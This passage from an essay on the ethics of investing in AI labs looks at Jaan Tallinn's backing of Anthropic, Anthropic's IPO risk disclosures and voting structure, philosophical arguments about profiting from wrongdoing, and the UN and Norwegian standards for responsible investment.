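| Saver in an index fund | Perhaps, from the news | Rarely | No | None; the fund's manager casts any votes |

An investor who backs a lab at its founding hardly counts as joining later. If founding the lab was wrong, an investor who knowingly paid for the founding took part in that wrong, and the prior-fault bar applies to him because of his own act.

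### Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic

The best-documented founding backer is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype. He invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 because he thought AI was dangerous and hoped to steer it. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he said that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He said it was great that Anthropic focused on safety, but "this is proliferation". By 2023 he thought his plan had failed. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than the other labs he had seen, but he was not sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be doing such dangerous work.

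In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast Manifold, Tallinn recalled that Demis Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and spend the lead on safety. Tallinn said this plan no longer worked once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI. His account counts against his own investment in Anthropic, although he did not draw that conclusion. If he is right, Anthropic helped to remove one way of slowing down, though OpenAI had probably done most of the damage already.

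In an online discussion, Tallinn agreed that it was fair to ask why someone so worried about AI invests in it. He said prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic if he had not. He also spends the proceeds of his investments on AI safety. He can give more when his shares are worth more, and he expects his gifts to be needed most if AI advances quickly.

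He is probably right that Anthropic would have found the money without him. Investors are easier to replace than researchers, since one person's dollars buy the same computing as another's. But the venture capitalist he displaced still had money to invest and could have put it into a different lab. And replacing a careless investor with a careful one does little good unless the careful one also gains some influence over the lab.

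Tallinn's record of influencing labs is mixed. The notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, say he invested partly for "a seat at the table" at organizations that might take too much risk. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would conflict with his work for groups such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that has called for a pause in AI development. He argued instead for a director he trusted, the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser. In 2026 he told Manifold that each stakeholder in Anthropic had less and less voice as the company grew, and that he did not think he could make any lab do something it didn't want to do.

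He concedes that his plan to give away the proceeds also has a practical weakness. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money might arrive too late if dangerous AI came very soon. Anthropic's stock market listing should reduce this problem.

All of this is Tallinn's attempt to justify his investment. He does not claim that anyone forced him to invest, and such a claim would be hard to believe. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or involve himself in work he thought dangerous. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

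### Whether investors can plead the race

Professional fund managers come closest to having an excuse, because they owe duties to their clients. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the offering, and they closed at $121.04 on 3 December. A manager who did not buy missed a gain of 46 per cent in two weeks and may lose clients as a result.

A fund manager's duty is to look after her clients' money, and she can do that without owning any particular company, unless she runs an index fund and has promised to follow the index. Nor does a promise to clients make it acceptable to endanger other people. A manager who thought a chemical plant was likely to poison a town could not justify buying new shares in it by pointing to her clients' returns. With AI, the clients would be among the people at risk.

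Investors are also badly placed to complain about the race because they help drive it. Tallinn told Manifold that labs had needed to release capable models as fast as possible to build revenue and investment. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, expects stock market investors to press Anthropic to build better models than its competitors. Months before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company has to balance their interests against a public mission.

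These are mostly predictions, and the rise in the share price suggests that the mission has not put many buyers off. But Anthropic's leaders seem to have taken the threat seriously. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The votes cannot protect them from a falling share price, which would matter because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may want to sell more.

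Some investors profit from the race whoever wins it. NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC took part in Anthropic's private share sale, and they all make or design components for AI computing. They can earn back some of what they invest when labs order more hardware. Google invests in Anthropic and also competes with it. Semafor notes a report that Hassabis was an early investor in Anthropic. If so, he is partly responsible for the competition he faces from Anthropic, because he helped fund it.

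### What Anthropic told its buyers

People who bought shares in the public offering had plenty of warning. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Mills reports that the company admitted its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that those models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

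Readers disagree about how frank the filing was. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down quite a lot to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at length about risks to investors but said little about risks to everyone else. Those 69,800 words would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary pace, so few buyers can have read them all. But the warning about humanity was in the headlines, so buyers could know about it without opening the document.

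Buying shares after such a warning is not quite voluntary exposure, because nobody pressures a shareholder to do anything after she has bought. Any fault of hers lies in the purchase itself, and the filing matters because she can no longer claim she didn't know what she was paying for. Nor does the warning make the purchase acceptable, since she can agree to risk her own savings but not to a risk of extinction on everyone else's behalf.

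Buyers also knew they would have almost no say. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the voting powers of the founders and the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders generally cannot affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". They gain some influence only if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' share of the vote is then split the same way as the public's. Google and the other companies in the private sale hold shares with no votes except where the law requires them, so any influence they have comes mainly from their business dealings with the lab.

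A shareholder who has no control over the lab is less responsible for what it does later. If Anthropic releases a model too early next March, the owner of a thousand shares could not have stopped it. But this lack of control also makes the purchase harder to defend for anyone who says she bought shares to make the lab more careful. Tallinn's hope of displacing investors who don't care about safety makes little sense for these shares, because the founders and the trust decide everything important no matter who owns the rest.

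A buyer of new shares could argue instead that funding a careful company without getting votes helps it grow without answering to impatient shareholders. That is a respectable reason if the company is careful and its growth weakens worse labs more than it spurs them on. She has to trust the founders to be careful, and can do nothing if they disappoint her. Someone who buys on the stock exchange can hardly make this argument, because none of her money reaches the company.

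### Profits from a race that others started

Even investors who did nothing wrong may owe something to the victims of a wrong they benefit from. The political philosopher Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who sincerely condemn an injustice cannot be content to keep what they gained from it while its victims are worse off. In his view, even someone who never sought the benefit can have a duty to compensate the victims. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), point out that a stolen bicycle can simply be returned to its owner, but that real wrongs are seldom so easy to undo. Avia Pasternak, in *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014), argues that people who willingly accept such benefits are in a different position from people who receive them without any choice.

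Pasternak's distinction is useful for shareholders. Suppose a teacher owns $75 worth of Anthropic through an index fund she has never looked at, and her neighbour bought 100 shares in the offering after reading the warnings. By 3 December the neighbour had made $3,804. If racing was wrong and produced part of their profits, he has much less reason than she does to say that his came to him without his choosing it. Judge Posner ruled in a similar spirit on Phillips's profit from the Ponzi scheme.

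In *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013), Carl Knight objects that the examples philosophers use to support such duties equally support a different principle, that people with undeserved good luck should help people with bad luck. If the teacher had won her $75 in a raffle, the victims of the race would seem to have just as strong a claim on it. The objection seems right about the teacher, whose gain was luck in either case, but it is less convincing about her neighbour, who chose to profit from this particular company.

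Some of Anthropic's value comes from useful products that it might have sold in a slower industry, and nobody knows how much. The worst harm people fear from the race has not happened, so there are no victims of it to compensate yet. Shareholders may do best to spend tainted profits on reducing the risk, roughly as Tallinn does, but this would not show that they were right to invest.

### Two standards for investors

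Large investors already have rules for deciding whether to own a company that does harm. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) base a business's responsibility on how closely it is involved in the harm. A business that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair it. If the harm is only linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship, the business does not have to repair it but should use its leverage to reduce it. The UN's human rights office confirmed in 2013 that the principles apply to institutional investors with minority stakes.

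Under these principles, an investor without leverage should try to gain some, and should consider ending the relationship if it can't. A fund that paid billions for new shares might count as contributing to any harm the lab does with the money, but a fund that bought a few shares on the exchange would normally only be linked to that harm.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenue, has used a different test. Its ethical guidelines allowed it to exclude a company if there was an unacceptable risk that the company would contribute to serious wrongs, such as grave human rights violations or severe environmental damage. A company's past conduct counted mainly as evidence of what it would do in the future. The fund excluded the mining company Rio Tinto in 2008 over pollution from the Grasberg mine in Indonesia. It readmitted Rio Tinto in 2019, after the company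 had sold its interest in the mine, even though the pollution remained.

The Norwegian test is easier to apply to a latecomer considering buying shares in a lab, because she only has to judge what the lab is likely to do from now on, not whether the founders were at fault in 2021. But the test gives no guidance about profits she has already made, whereas the UN principles at least require a business that contributed to a harm to help repair it. Neither standard was written for a race between AI labs, and the UN principles are especially awkward to apply to a catastrophe that may never happen.

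In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while a committee reviewed the guidelines. The government worried that the fund might have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which make up a large part of the world market it tries to track. For an investor of that size, staying out can mean giving up a good deal of the market's growth. That pressure is real, but it comes from the fund's decision to track the market, and Norway can change that decision.
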